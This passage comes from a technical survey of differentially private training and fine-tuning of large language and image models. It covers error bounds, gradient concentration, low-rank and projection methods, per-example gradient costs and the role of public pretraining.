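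With some boundaries, the error depends much less on the dimension. Jain and Thakurta also gave a private algorithm for parameters that are non-negative and have a fixed sum. Its error grows only with log d, but it falls more slowly with the number of records n, as 1/n^(1/3).

The dependence on d disappears only when the domain is unbounded and the gradients stay within a few directions. Liu and Lu showed with their extended loss that removing the boundary of the domain isn't enough by itself. That loss adds a penalty for distance from the original set, and noise in any direction increases the distance, so the gradients no longer lie in the space that the records span.

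### Gradients that fade instead of vanishing

In a neural network, the gradients outside the main directions are probably small but not zero. Li, Liu and colleagues defined a condition for this case, which they call restricted Lipschitz continuity. For every number k from 0 to d, there must be k directions such that the part of the gradient outside them has length at most G_k:

‖(I − P_k)∇F(θ)‖ ≤ G_k for every θ.

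Here F is the average loss, and P_k keeps only the part of a vector in the k chosen directions. The directions may depend on k but not on θ, so for each k they stay fixed throughout training. G₀ is the ordinary limit on the gradient's length, and G_k falls to zero by k = d. For a generalised linear model with data of rank r, it reaches zero at k = r.

Their theorem covers convex losses without a boundary. Let D be the distance from the starting point to the best solution. If G_k falls at least as fast as G₀k^(−c) for some c above 1/2, the excess risk of DP-SGD is, for any choice of k, at most about

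G₀D × [ √(k log(1/δ)) / (nε) + k^(−c) ].

The first term is the harm from noise in the k main directions, and the second comes from the gradient outside them. The k that balances the two terms gives an error of

G₀D × ( √log(1/δ) / (nε) )^(2c/(1+2c)).

The number of parameters no longer appears. The table gives the result for 100,000 examples with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, omitting constants, which grow as c approaches 1/2.

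| Decay rate c | Best k | Error in units of G₀D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 29,000 | 0.002 |
| 1 | about 1,900 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | about 90 | 0.0001 |

For c = 1, the result is (√13.8 / 300,000)^(2/3) ≈ 0.0005, whether the model has a billion parameters or a trillion. The sampling error of 1/√n, about 0.003, is larger than all three figures, so under these assumptions privacy adds less error than the limited size of the dataset does. The developer doesn't have to find the main directions, because k affects only the learning rate and the strength of a mild pull towards the starting point.

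The proof has to account for the noise moving the weights a distance of order √d from the best solution. Li, Liu and colleagues sort the directions into groups: the k most important, the next k, the next 2k, the next 4k and so on. With a billion parameters and k = 1,900, this makes about 20 groups. In a group of m directions, the noise moves the weights by a distance proportional to √m, while the gradient is at most about m^(−c). The possible damage is the product of the two, m^(1/2 − c), which shrinks from one group to the next only if c is above 1/2. In that case, the total over all groups stays small.

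However, the running time still depends on d. The proof uses about n² + d log²d steps, each on one record. For a billion parameters and 100,000 examples, that is over 400 billion steps, or more than four million passes over the data. Fewer steps may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a small error for a run of realistic length.

In other respects, the theorem's conditions may be stricter than necessary. Li, Liu and colleagues tested it on 10,000 artificial records at ε = 2 by searching for the point with the smallest average distance to the records, using a distance that can weight each coordinate differently. The error grew with the dimension when the weights were equal, but stayed almost constant when they fell as 1/√k or 1/k along the coordinates. Since the gradient depends on the square roots of the weights, G_k falls only as k^(−1/4) or k^(−1/2) in these two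 cases, which is too slow to meet the theorem's conditions.

### What the gradients look like in fine-tuning

In the same paper, Li, Liu and colleagues measured gradients in a real language model. They privately fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained model, to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. They used at least 60,000 examples and ε = 8, and trained only two kinds of matrices in the model's attention layers, about 7 million parameters. Accuracy was about 90%, against 92% without privacy. Image classifiers with 10 to 20 million parameters lose far more accuracy when trained privately from scratch, so the parameter count alone can't explain how well private training works.

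They ran 2,000 updates, ten times as many as the model needed, and saved the average clipped gradient from each one before adding noise. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions that account for most of these vectors' length. A few directions stood out, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the gradients align with each direction, fell roughly as k^(−0.6) over the top 1,000.

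That exponent is above 1/2, but it isn't the theorem's c, because a singular value describes one direction, whereas G_k limits everything outside the top k directions together. If the singular values followed k^(−0.6) exactly and without end, the typical length outside the top k would fall only as about k^(−0.1), which is much too slow. For 2,000 gradients with that spectrum, the top 100 directions would hold about 80% of the squared length. That is a strong concentration for a model with 7 million parameters, but the remaining 20% is not negligible.

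A second experiment gives better evidence that the remainder doesn't matter. Li, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model again, keeping only the part of each gradient in the top 10, 20 or 100 directions, while still adding noise to all 7 million coordinates. With 100 directions, the model reached its original accuracy, so nearly everything it needed to learn was in those directions. The experiment isn't a private training method, because the directions came from gradients without noise. It also covers only one small model on an easy task with two possible answers. Li, Liu and colleagues say it doesn't fully establish their condition, even near the final weights.

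Another measure of a task's difficulty is its intrinsic dimension. To find it, researchers train the model within random subspaces of the parameter space and look for the smallest one that gives nearly the original performance. Chunyuan Li and colleagues published such measurements in 2018, and Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues later used the idea to explain why fine-tuning language models works so well.

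Training in a random subspace can succeed only if there are very many good solutions. In three dimensions, a random line through the starting point almost always meets a given plane but almost never meets a given line, because lying on a plane imposes one condition on a point and lying on a line imposes two. Similarly, the intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of conditions a good model must satisfy, and a larger model can have far more parameters without having more conditions to meet.

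A low intrinsic dimension suggests that gradients are concentrated, but Li, Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as proof. The definition doesn't specify how often a random subspace has to succeed. It also concerns random subspaces, whereas their theorem needs one fixed set of directions that captures the gradients throughout training.

### More parameters than records

Large models often have more parameters than a private dataset has records, and theoretical results for this case are mixed. In Bombari and Mondelli's random features model, the accuracy lost to privacy doesn't grow with the number of parameters. Low rank doesn't explain this, because the features span at least as many directions as there are records. For this model, Jain and Thakurta's bound gives an error of order √n/ε, and that of Song and colleagues gives 1/ε at best. Both bounds are too weak to be useful at ordinary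 values of ε. The restricted Lipschitz condition doesn't help, because it gives the same bound for generalised linear models.

The accuracy lost to noise stays low because each parameter in a larger model needs to move less. Bombari and Mondelli set the clipping length in proportion to √d, which is about the typical length of a gradient in this model. They set the total training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, in proportion to 1/d. A wider network can train for less time because more parameters contribute to each prediction.

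The noise that builds up in one parameter is proportional to the clipping length times the training time, and therefore to 1/√d. A prediction combines the noise from d parameters, which makes the noise about √d times larger. The two factors cancel, so the noise in the prediction depends only on the number of inputs divided by nε. In simulations with 100 inputs, 2,000 records and ε = 4, the test loss with privacy fell as the model grew, then levelled off close to the loss without privacy. The best number of training steps also fell as the model grew, which the theory predicts.

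In the random features model, extra parameters don't add anything new to learn, because the number of inputs stays the same. In linear regression, each parameter belongs to its own input, and the result is different. Bombari, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates*, studied this problem with Gaussian data when d and n grow in proportion. If all input directions vary by similar amounts, the best possible excess risk is, up to constants,

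d/n + (d/n)²/ρ,

where ρ is the limit on the average privacy loss from the section on noise-based guarantees. They proved both that a version of private gradient descent reaches this error and that no private algorithm can beat it.

With 100 records per parameter and ρ = 0.5, the privacy term is 2% as large as the first term. When there are as many parameters as records, both terms are of order 1 or more, and the model learns little useful. This setting has no low effective dimension to exploit, so only more data helps.

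The same authors also considered inputs whose variation falls off as a power law, which is closer to the case the effective-dimension view describes. For these inputs, the error falls as a power of n/d, with an exponent that depends on both how fast the variation falls off and the privacy level. A stricter guarantee can therefore make the model improve more slowly as data are added, and this penalty would grow with the dataset.

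Directions that the data leave free can even be dangerous. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, analysed objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term to the loss and then minimises the sum. Let γ = d/n, and let ν be the strength of the random term. As the penalty on large parameters goes to zero, and with a loss close to squared error, the random term adds

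γ² / (1 − γ)³ × ν²

to the squared error of the estimated coefficients when γ is below 1. The factor in front of ν² is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 810 at γ = 0.9. When there are more parameters than records, the error becomes infinite for any ν above zero, although without privacy it stays finite.

This happens because the random term tilts the loss. The curvature of the loss keeps the parameters from sliding far in directions that the data constrain, but the loss is flat in directions that no training record uses, so nothing stops them there. The training error stays finite, at γ/(γ − 1) × ν², because sliding in the flat directions doesn't change the predictions for the training records. New records have components in those directions, so the predictions for them fail.

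A penalty on large parameters prevents the infinite error, and DP-SGD takes a limited number of steps, so the parameters can't drift forever. But the result shows that noise in a flat direction is harmless only if that direction doesn't affect the error on future data either. In a fine-tuned language model, that depends on how closely the model's later inputs resemble the fine-tuning data.

### From fine-tuning to training from scratch

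Fine-tuning favours this view because the weights start near a good solution, but measurements on image models suggest that gradients are also concentrated in training from scratch. In *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026) privately trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured the effective rank of each layer's gradient matrix as the square of the sum of its singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. A matrix with r equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of r. At ε = 4, the effective rank in a typical layer early in training was 6 before the noise was added and 483 afterwards. For one of the networks, the corresponding figures were about 11 and 197.

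This property is weaker than the one the theorem of Li, Liu and colleagues requires. A gradient matrix can have low rank at every step while its main directions keep changing, so over a whole run the gradients can span the entire parameter space. Li, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers trained without privacy, in which the gradients settled into a small subspace that stayed stable for long periods, so at least some networks come closer to meeting the theorem's condition.

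The image experiments also cast doubt on the claim that noise outside the main directions does no harm. Shanmugam and colleagues set all the singular values of each noisy update equal, as the Muon optimiser does. This reduces the influence of noise when the main directions of the gradient are still recognisable. On a large network with batches of 4,096, accuracy improved by 20.9% over DP-SGD. The improvement should have been smaller if DP-SGD already adapted fully to the few useful directions. But part of it may come from the optimiser itself, since Muon also speeds up training without privacy.

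With small batches the change made results worse, because the noise hid the main directions and the method amplified the noise. The batch size needed to recover the main directions grows with √a + √b for a layer with an a × b matrix. For a 512 × 4,608 layer, this sum is about 90, whereas the square root of the layer's parameter count is about 1,500. Under this formula, wider layers still need larger batches, but the increase is much smaller than the length of the noise vector suggests.

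The difficulty of the task also mattered. With the same network, noise multiplier and batch size of 4,096, the gradient was 1.75 times as long as the noise on CIFAR-10 but only 0.2 times as long on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and the same number of training images. Shanmugam and colleagues also cite findings that the number of directions holding most of the gradient rises with the complexity of the task.

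Language model pretraining is a far more complex task than either, and none of the measurements described here were taken throughout a language model's pretraining. A small effective dimension at one model size would also not show how the error scales. If the number of useful directions doubles whenever the parameter count doubles, the error still grows with √d, only from a lower starting point. Testing the view for frontier-sized models would require measuring gradients throughout pretraining at several model sizes and checking whether the main directions stay the same.

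One reason to expect more directions in pretraining is that a language model has to learn a vast number of facts that each appear in a small share of the text. If it stores them in directions that few gradients use, noise drowns out the signal most easily there. VaultGemma's low score on TriviaQA would fit this explanation. But differential privacy also limits what a model can learn from any handful of records, regardless of the geometry of its gradients, and that alone could make rare facts hard to learn.

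Another gap is that nearly all the theorems assume a convex loss. Song and colleagues extended their result to some non-convex losses, proving that private gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient's length is at most about L√r/(nε). Such a point need not be a good solution, and the result still requires predictions to depend on a single inner product. In a deep network, training the earlier layers changes the features that reach the last layer, so the space that contains the gradients changes too.

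## The view that training few parameters is enough

DP-SGD adds noise only to the parameters it trains. A developer who adapts a pretrained model can freeze most of its weights, which then need no noise because the private data never change them. The d in the noise formula becomes the number of trained parameters, which can be a thousandth of the total. On this view, developers can fine-tune a model of any size privately as long as they train only a small part of it.

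### Low-rank adapters

Most layers of a language model multiply their input by a weight matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes that matrix, W, and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + L × R.

If W has a rows and b columns, L is a × r and R is r × b, where the rank r is small, such as 4 or 16. L and R together have r(a + b) entries, while W has a × b. For a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA trains 80,000 parameters instead of 100 million, and the noise vector is about 35 times shorter. The reduction grows with the model, because doubling the width of a layer quadruples the entries of W but only doubles those of L and R.

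The private version runs DP-SGD on L and R, so every entry of both matrices receives noise. L × R starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. The method can't learn a correction of rank above r.

The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has about 125 million parameters. Training only rank-4 corrections to two 768 × 768 matrices in each of its 12 layers involves 4 × (768 + 768) × 2 × 12 = 147,456 parameters, so the noise vector is about 29 times shorter than in full fine-tuning.

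Adapters, an older method, insert small new layers between the existing ones. Each new layer compresses its input to r numbers, transforms them, expands the result to the original width and adds it to the input. Again, only the new parameters receive noise.

### Bias terms

Many layers also add a constant, the bias, to each of their outputs. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights but only 10,000 biases. *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models* (2022) describes a method that trains only the biases, so only they need noise. A bias shifts an output by the same amount whatever the layer's inputs are, so this method can't change how much weight the layer gives each input. The gradients take little computation, because an example's gradient for the biases is the sum of the layer's output gradients over the example's tokens.

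### Projecting the gradient onto a subspace

Projection methods can update all the parameters but restrict each update to k directions. They project each example's gradient onto those directions, which leaves k numbers per example. They clip these numbers, sum them over the batch, add noise to the k sums and convert the result back into an update for the whole model. The conversion is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee. The model can't learn anything that requires moving in other directions, so the choice of directions is critical.

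Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, learn the directions from a short training run. They fine-tune all the parameters for one pass over the data, save the weights at intervals and find the directions that account for most of the weights' movement. They use 32 or 64 directions for RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter text model from Meta. With 32 directions, the noise vector is about 2,000 times shorter than in full fine-tuning.

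The main results at ε = 1 are close to those without privacy. On SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was 93.3% with privacy and 95.1% without. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy was 86.5% with privacy and 87.8% without.

However, the short training run also uses private data. Zheng and colleagues made that run private, using ε = 3 to find the directions and ε = 1 for the training that followed. Accuracy fell to 78.9% on SST-2 and 35.8% on MNLI, where random guessing gives about 33%. They therefore recommend taking the directions from a public dataset for a similar task. With directions from IMDB, another collection of film reviews, private training on SST-2 reached 90.1% accuracy at ε = 4.

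The main SST-2 result at the same ε is 93.2%, higher than with either the borrowed or the privately learned directions. This suggests that the directions used for the main result were computed from the private dataset without added noise. If so, the stated ε doesn't cover the whole procedure.

Mulrooney, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection*, found that clipping and noise hid the main directions of each layer's gradient, much as noise did in the image experiments by Shanmugam and colleagues. Their method, DP-GRAPE, uses random directions instead, which it can change during training. Choosing random directions requires no data, so it uses none of the privacy budget.

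But random directions don't avoid the cost of dimension, because they contain so little of the gradient. Take a model with a million parameters, a gradient of length 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The noise vector has a length of 1,000, so the cosine of the angle between the noisy update and the gradient is about 1/1,000. Now project onto 100 random directions:

1. The projected gradient has a length of about 0.01, since √(100 / 1,000,000) = 0.01.
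2. The developer can lower the clipping threshold in the same proportion, which also lowers the noise. The noise is then about 10 times as long as the projected gradient, instead of 1,000 times.
3. The projected gradient itself has a cosine of only 0.01 with the full gradient. The noise reduces this by another factor of 10, which gives 1/1,000 again.

The number of directions cancels out, which is consistent with Mulrooney and colleagues' theorem. Their bound on the squared gradient length at the end of training is about √(d log(1/δ)) / (nε), where d is the full parameter count, and this is the same as for DP-SGD. Learned directions can do better because they may contain most of the gradient.

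### One noisy number per step

Zeroth-order methods reduce projection to a single dimension. At each step, the algorithm draws one random direction and measures every example's loss with the weights shifted slightly forward and then slightly backward along it. The difference between the two losses gives the slope in that direction, a single number per example. The algorithm clips these numbers, averages them, adds noise to the average and moves the weights along the direction in proportion to the result.

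This saves a lot of memory, since the algorithm never computes a gradient. But each step explores only one random direction. In Mulrooney and colleagues' tests, a zeroth-order method called DPZero needed about ten times as many steps as DP-GRAPE. DPZero also took more than six times as long to fine-tune a 6.7-billion-parameter model on a reading comprehension task.

They also compared four private methods on RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters. The table shows each method's average accuracy over six classification tasks, each with 512 training examples per class. DP-Adam is the private version of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

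| Method | What receives noise | ε = 2 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Adam | every parameter | 73.5% | 77.6% |
| DP-GRAPE | randomly projected gradients in most layers | 74.4% | 78.6% |
| Private LoRA | low-rank corrections | 71.7% | 76.3% |
| DPZero | one number per step | 71.3% | 74.4% |

The number of noisy coordinates does not decide the outcome. If it did, DPZero would be the best method and DP-Adam the worst. However, fewer coordinates did help within DP-GRAPE, where accuracy dropped noticeably as the number of directions per layer rose from 4 to 256. Mulrooney and colleagues recommend using fewer than 16.

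### How full fine-tuning caught up

The first strong results for this view came in October 2021, when Da Yu and colleagues released *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on four classification tasks at ε = 6.7. Private LoRA, which trained a number of parameters equal to 0.94% of the model's total, averaged 87.2% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for private training of all the parameters and 91.8% for full fine-tuning without privacy.

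Some researchers have suggested that adding noise to every weight can erase what the model learned in pretraining, especially when the private dataset is small. With LoRA, the noise can disturb the pretrained weights in only a few directions.

In the same month, Li, Tramèr and colleagues trained all the parameters and got nearly the same accuracy as Yu and colleagues had with LoRA. The table compares the results for RoBERTa-large. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and in QNLI, it judges whether a sentence answers a question.

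| | Trained share | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private LoRA, ε = 6.7 | 0.94% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| Private full fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 100% | 87.0% | 87.5% | 91.1% | 93.8% |

The guarantees are closer than they look, because a tighter accountant gives an ε of about 6.7 to 7.2 for the full fine-tuning runs.

Yu and colleagues later attributed their poor result for full fine-tuning to badly chosen settings and low numerical precision. Li, Tramèr and colleagues had found a precision bug in the code for an earlier method. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains how such errors can arise. Training with 16-bit numbers often multiplies the loss by a large factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, then divides the gradients by the same factor. Clipping reduces the gradients to a fixed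 size before this division, so the division makes them far too small.

Experiments with GPT-2 show even more clearly that the number of noisy coordinates doesn't predict the result. Li, Tramèr and colleagues trained GPT-2 to turn tables of restaurant facts into sentences and scored the output by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text. At ε = 8, full fine-tuning scored 63.2 and LoRA, with about 0.15 million trained parameters, scored 63.4. Prefix-tuning, which trains about 10 million parameters in extra vectors placed before the model's input, scored only 49.3. Training just the top two layers scored 26.9.

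Weak baselines still make full fine-tuning look worse than it is. Zheng and colleagues report 33.5% on MNLI for private full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base at ε = 4, but Li, Tramèr and colleagues reached about 82% with the same model at ε = 3. Zheng and colleagues used batches of 32 and a clipping threshold of 10, although private training usually needs large batches and a low threshold. The best existing method in their comparison scored 86.9% on SST-2 at ε = 1. *LAP2* (Mohammady, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.2% for the same model with ordinary Gaussian noise at ε = 0.54, a much stricter guarantee.

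Other recent gains also need independent tests. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that learns how much to clip and how much noise to add for each low-rank adapter. It reportedly performed 5.6% better on average than seven other methods, with 71% fewer training steps. But *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) re-examined 11 private training methods for images and found that only seven fully kept their advantage on new datasets or models. Noise makes results vary between runs, so one lucky run can be mistaken for an improvement in the method.

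### Fewer noisy coordinates or a better start

Larger pretrained models do better under the same privacy budget. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on MNLI, privacy lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa-base by 4.1 percentage points and that of RoBERTa-large by only 2.4. They also fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 with LoRA on DART, a harder task of describing tables in words. At ε = 6.8, the BLEU score rose from 38.5 for GPT-2 Small to 43.8 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Privacy lowered the score by 5.1 points for GPT-2 Medium, 4.4 for GPT-2 Large and 4.3 for GPT-2 XL.

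LoRA can't explain why larger models do better, because Li, Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained every parameter. They chose the training settings on the smallest model of each type and reused them for the larger ones, so the settings didn't favour the larger models.

Pretraining is a more likely explanation, because it gives the model a better starting point. At ε = 8, a GPT-2 model trained from scratch on the restaurant task scored 24.2, while the pretrained model scored 63.2 with the same number of noisy coordinates. The form of the task matters too. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words during pretraining, so Li, Tramèr and colleagues had it classify film reviews by choosing "awesome" or "terrible" for a missing word. This raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy from 86.1% to 91.9% at ε = 3, again without reducing the number of noisy coordinates.

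Full fine-tuning can work even when the worst-case bounds seem to rule it out. Mulrooney and colleagues used DP-Adam to train all 2.7 billion parameters of a model from Meta's OPT family on at most about 2,000 film reviews. At ε = 6, the model reached 93.2% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 56.3% before fine-tuning. The convex formula from the barrier view gives an error above 10 for these numbers, but a blind guess has an error of at most 1.

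LoRA's clearest advantage is that it needs less memory and time. Yu and colleagues measured 27.9 GB of memory and 715 seconds per pass over the data for private full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, compared with 6.1 GB and 271 seconds for private LoRA. The memory saved lets a developer start from a larger pretrained model, which improves accuracy indirectly.

So far, the evidence suggests that starting weights and memory matter more than the number of coordinates that receive noise. This could change for larger models, because noise grows faster with model size in full fine-tuning than in LoRA.

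### The cost of per-example gradients

Private training uses so much memory because it must clip each example's gradient before summing the gradients. The simplest implementation stores all the gradients of a batch at once. With a billion trained parameters and four bytes per number, one gradient takes 4 GB and a batch of 1,000 takes 4 TB. Processing examples one at a time avoids this, but it uses the hardware inefficiently.

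Ghost clipping, which Li, Tramèr and colleagues developed from earlier methods, computes the length of each gradient without forming the gradient itself. Suppose an example has T tokens. For token t, let a_t be the input to a layer and g_t the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The example's gradient for the weight matrix is the sum of the products g_t a_tᵀ over all tokens, and its squared length is

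Σ_s Σ_t (a_s · a_t)(g_s · g_t),

where s and t both run over the T tokens. Ordinary training already computes a_t and g_t, so the algorithm needs only two T × T tables of inner products. GPT-2's embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors, has about 50,000 × 768 weights, so one gradient has about 38 million entries. For an example of 256 tokens, the two tables have about 131,000 entries in total.

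Once it has the lengths, the algorithm multiplies each example's loss by min(1, C/length). A second backward pass produces the sum of the clipped gradients directly. Training uses almost as little memory as it would without privacy, but the extra pass takes time.

The Book-Keeping algorithm in *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) removes the second pass by saving intermediate results from the first. Bu and colleagues reported that it used 3% more time and 1% more memory than ordinary training on a version of GPT-2 with 800 million parameters.

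McKenna, Andrew and colleagues avoid ghost clipping in Google's library because programmers have to adapt it to each type of layer and it is hard to check for errors. Instead, the library computes gradients for small groups of examples. In their tests on a single GPU, private training of transformers ran at 62% to 75% of the normal speed.

### Splitting a model across many machines

A very large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so each GPU holds only part of every gradient. Clipping depends on the length of the whole gradient, so the GPUs have to exchange their partial lengths before any of them can clip. This can leave them idle much of the time.

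*Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave each device its own clipping threshold, so that it could clip its part of each example's gradient without waiting for the others. But one example can then affect all K devices up to their thresholds, so the noise on each device has to be √K times larger relative to its threshold to keep the same guarantee. If the gradient is spread evenly across the devices, each part is √K times shorter than the whole, and the developer can lower the thresholds to cancel the increase.

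Real gradients are uneven, and separate clipping thresholds can distort the balance between different parts of the model. He et al. saw this when they clipped each layer of a small image classifier separately. At ε = 8, accuracy was 67.8% with fixed thresholds for each layer and 73.9% with one threshold for the whole gradient. Using a small part of the privacy budget to adjust the thresholds during training removed most or all of the accuracy gap.

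Bu and colleagues adapted ZeRO, a standard system that divides a model's parameters, gradients and optimiser data among many GPUs. Training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so 100 billion parameters need 1.6 TB, or about 6 GB on each of 256 GPUs. Their private version ran at more than 95% of the normal speed with 26 billion trained parameters, and they scaled it to 100 billion. These tests measured speed and memory, so they show that the computation is feasible but not that the model would be accurate.

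### The largest privately fine-tuned models

He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, using LoRA and separate thresholds for each device. They used fewer than 15,000 examples to train the model to summarise chat conversations. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with a human-written summary.

| Model | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | Without privacy |
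|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.8 | 25.3 | 29.9 | 39.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 35.7 | 41.3 | 42.0 | 45.9 |

At ε = 1, GPT-3 outperformed GPT-2-XL trained without privacy. Privacy also lowered GPT-3's score much less, by 4.6 points compared with 14.1 for GPT-2-XL. However, GPT-3 scored 34.2 without fine-tuning when given four worked examples in its prompt. Private fine-tuning at ε = 0.25 improved on that by only 1.5 points, so most of GPT-3's advantage at that setting came from pretraining.

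Since then, Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines, according to McKenna, Andrew and colleagues. Mulrooney and colleagues used DP-GRAPE on a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, which was too large for DP-Adam on a single 80 GB GPU. The model scored 94.2% on SST-2 at ε = 6. Larger models did not score higher on every task; on reading comprehension, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 79.5 and the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 82.0.

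The GPT-3 experiment tested private training with a very large frozen model, but it added noise to relatively few coordinates. Bu and colleagues put the trained share at about 0.1%, or roughly 175 million parameters, fewer than in full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large. The same share of a trillion-parameter model would be a billion parameters, fewer than the 2.7 billion that Mulrooney and colleagues trained with DP-Adam. The amount of noise alone is therefore unlikely to prevent private fine-tuning at that size, at least for tasks that the pretrained model can almost do already.

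## The view that public pretraining resolves the problem

Private fine-tuning works best when the pretrained model can almost do the task already. Many researchers therefore recommend learning as much as possible from public data and using the private data only at the end. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) supports this with the BLEU scores that Li, Tramèr and colleagues reported for GPT-2 on the restaurant task.

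| | Without privacy | ε = 8 | Cost of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With public pretraining | 69.46 | 63.19 | 6.27 |
| Without pretraining | 65.73 | 24.25 | 41.48 |

Without differential privacy, pretraining adds only 3.73 points, so a model can learn the task almost as well from the restaurant data alone. At ε = 8, it adds 38.94 points. General knowledge of language can't easily explain such a large difference, so Ganesh and colleagues looked for a part of training that noise disrupts and pretraining replaces.

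### Choosing a basin

The loss of a neural network resembles a landscape with many basins, some deeper than others. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the weights first move from their random starting point into one basin and then descend to its bottom, and that this second phase is close to a convex problem. Near the starting point, the gradient points towards a good basin but is weak, so noise can easily push the weights into a worse one.

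Public data can provide a rough idea of the task, which is enough to choose a basin in the loss landscape. The exact position of the minimum within that basin depends on details of the private task that public data may lack.

Private algorithms are known to be bad at choosing among many options. Suppose we have d coins with different chances of landing heads, and we want to find the k coins with the highest chances. Without privacy, tossing each coin a number of times proportional to log d is enough for any k. A private algorithm needs about √k × log d tosses per coin. Researchers have turned this into a training problem by constructing a loss with one basin per coin.

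### A problem that needs both datasets

Ganesh and colleagues also constructed an artificial training problem in which neither public nor private data are enough alone. For any whole number p, the model has p⁴ parameters in a group θ₁ and p parameters in a group θ₂. The developer has p public records and p² private ones, with ε = 1. The loss is

ℓ₁(θ₁) + p × q(θ₁) × ℓ₂(θ₂).

ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ measure the squared distance from two unknown averages. The factor q is zero at the starting point and rises to 1 as θ₁ enters the right basin, so training can't improve θ₂ until it has found that basin.

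Estimating an average of d numbers from n records gives a squared error of about 1/n without privacy and 1/n + d/(n²ε²) with it. The table applies these formulas to both groups, ignoring constants.

| | Error from θ₁ | Error from θ₂, multiplied by p |
|---|---|---|
| Public data alone | 1/p | p × 1/p = 1 |
| Private data alone | 1/p² + p⁴/p⁴ ≈ 1 | p × (1/p² + p/p⁴) ≈ 1/p |

With p = 100, θ₁ has 100 million parameters, and the developer has 100 public records and 10,000 private ones. Training on either dataset alone leaves an error of order 1. Training on the public records first and then running DP-SGD on the private ones reduces the error to about 1/100, ignoring logarithmic factors.

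In a second version, the public records contain no information about θ₂, so even an unlimited number of them would not be enough, but they still lead θ₁ to the right basin. This version is closer to ordinary pretraining, where public text is plentiful but differs from the private data.

Both results depend on private data being scarce. With enough private records, DP-SGD could find the basin without public data. Ganesh and colleagues therefore take their theorem to mean that a little public data can greatly reduce the amount of private data needed.

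### Evidence that early noise does more harm

If noise mainly disrupts which basin the model settles into, public data should help more before private training than after it. Ganesh and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, using 2,000 images as public data and 58,000 as private data. They made 200 passes over the public images and varied how many came before private training and how many came after. Accuracy was highest when all 200 came before, although the benefit levelled off after about 100. The pattern was the same when the public images came from a different dataset.

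They also trained without public data and reduced the noise in either the first or the last pass. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with less noise in the first pass and 52.0% with less noise in the last. At ε = 1, the difference was 0.4 points, about the same as the variation between runs. In convex problems, by contrast, reducing noise towards the end of training helps more.

A third experiment used LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. Ganesh and colleagues trained three speech recognition models: one on all the data without privacy, one privately on 90% of the data, and one on the remaining 10% without privacy, as public pretraining, and then privately on the 90%. Both private models had ε = 9.8. The researchers then measured the loss at weights between those of the three models. The model with public pretraining lay in the same basin as the non-private one, while a ridge of higher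 loss separated the fully private model from both.

The ridge is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 results. Reordering the units inside a network changes its weights but not its predictions, so a ridge can also separate two equally good models.

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, explain the harm from early noise by the curvature of the loss. With the best possible learning rate, they estimate that one step of DP-SGD improves the loss, per record processed, by

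½‖G‖⁴ / [ B × GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) + σ² × tr(H) / (Bc²) ].

Here G is the true gradient, H is the matrix of curvatures, Σ describes how gradients vary between records, B is the batch size and c is the average factor by which clipping scales the gradients. Only the last term in the denominator contains the privacy noise σ, and it is proportional to tr(H), the sum of the curvatures. A larger batch reduces this term but increases the first one, so it can't fully remove the slowdown.

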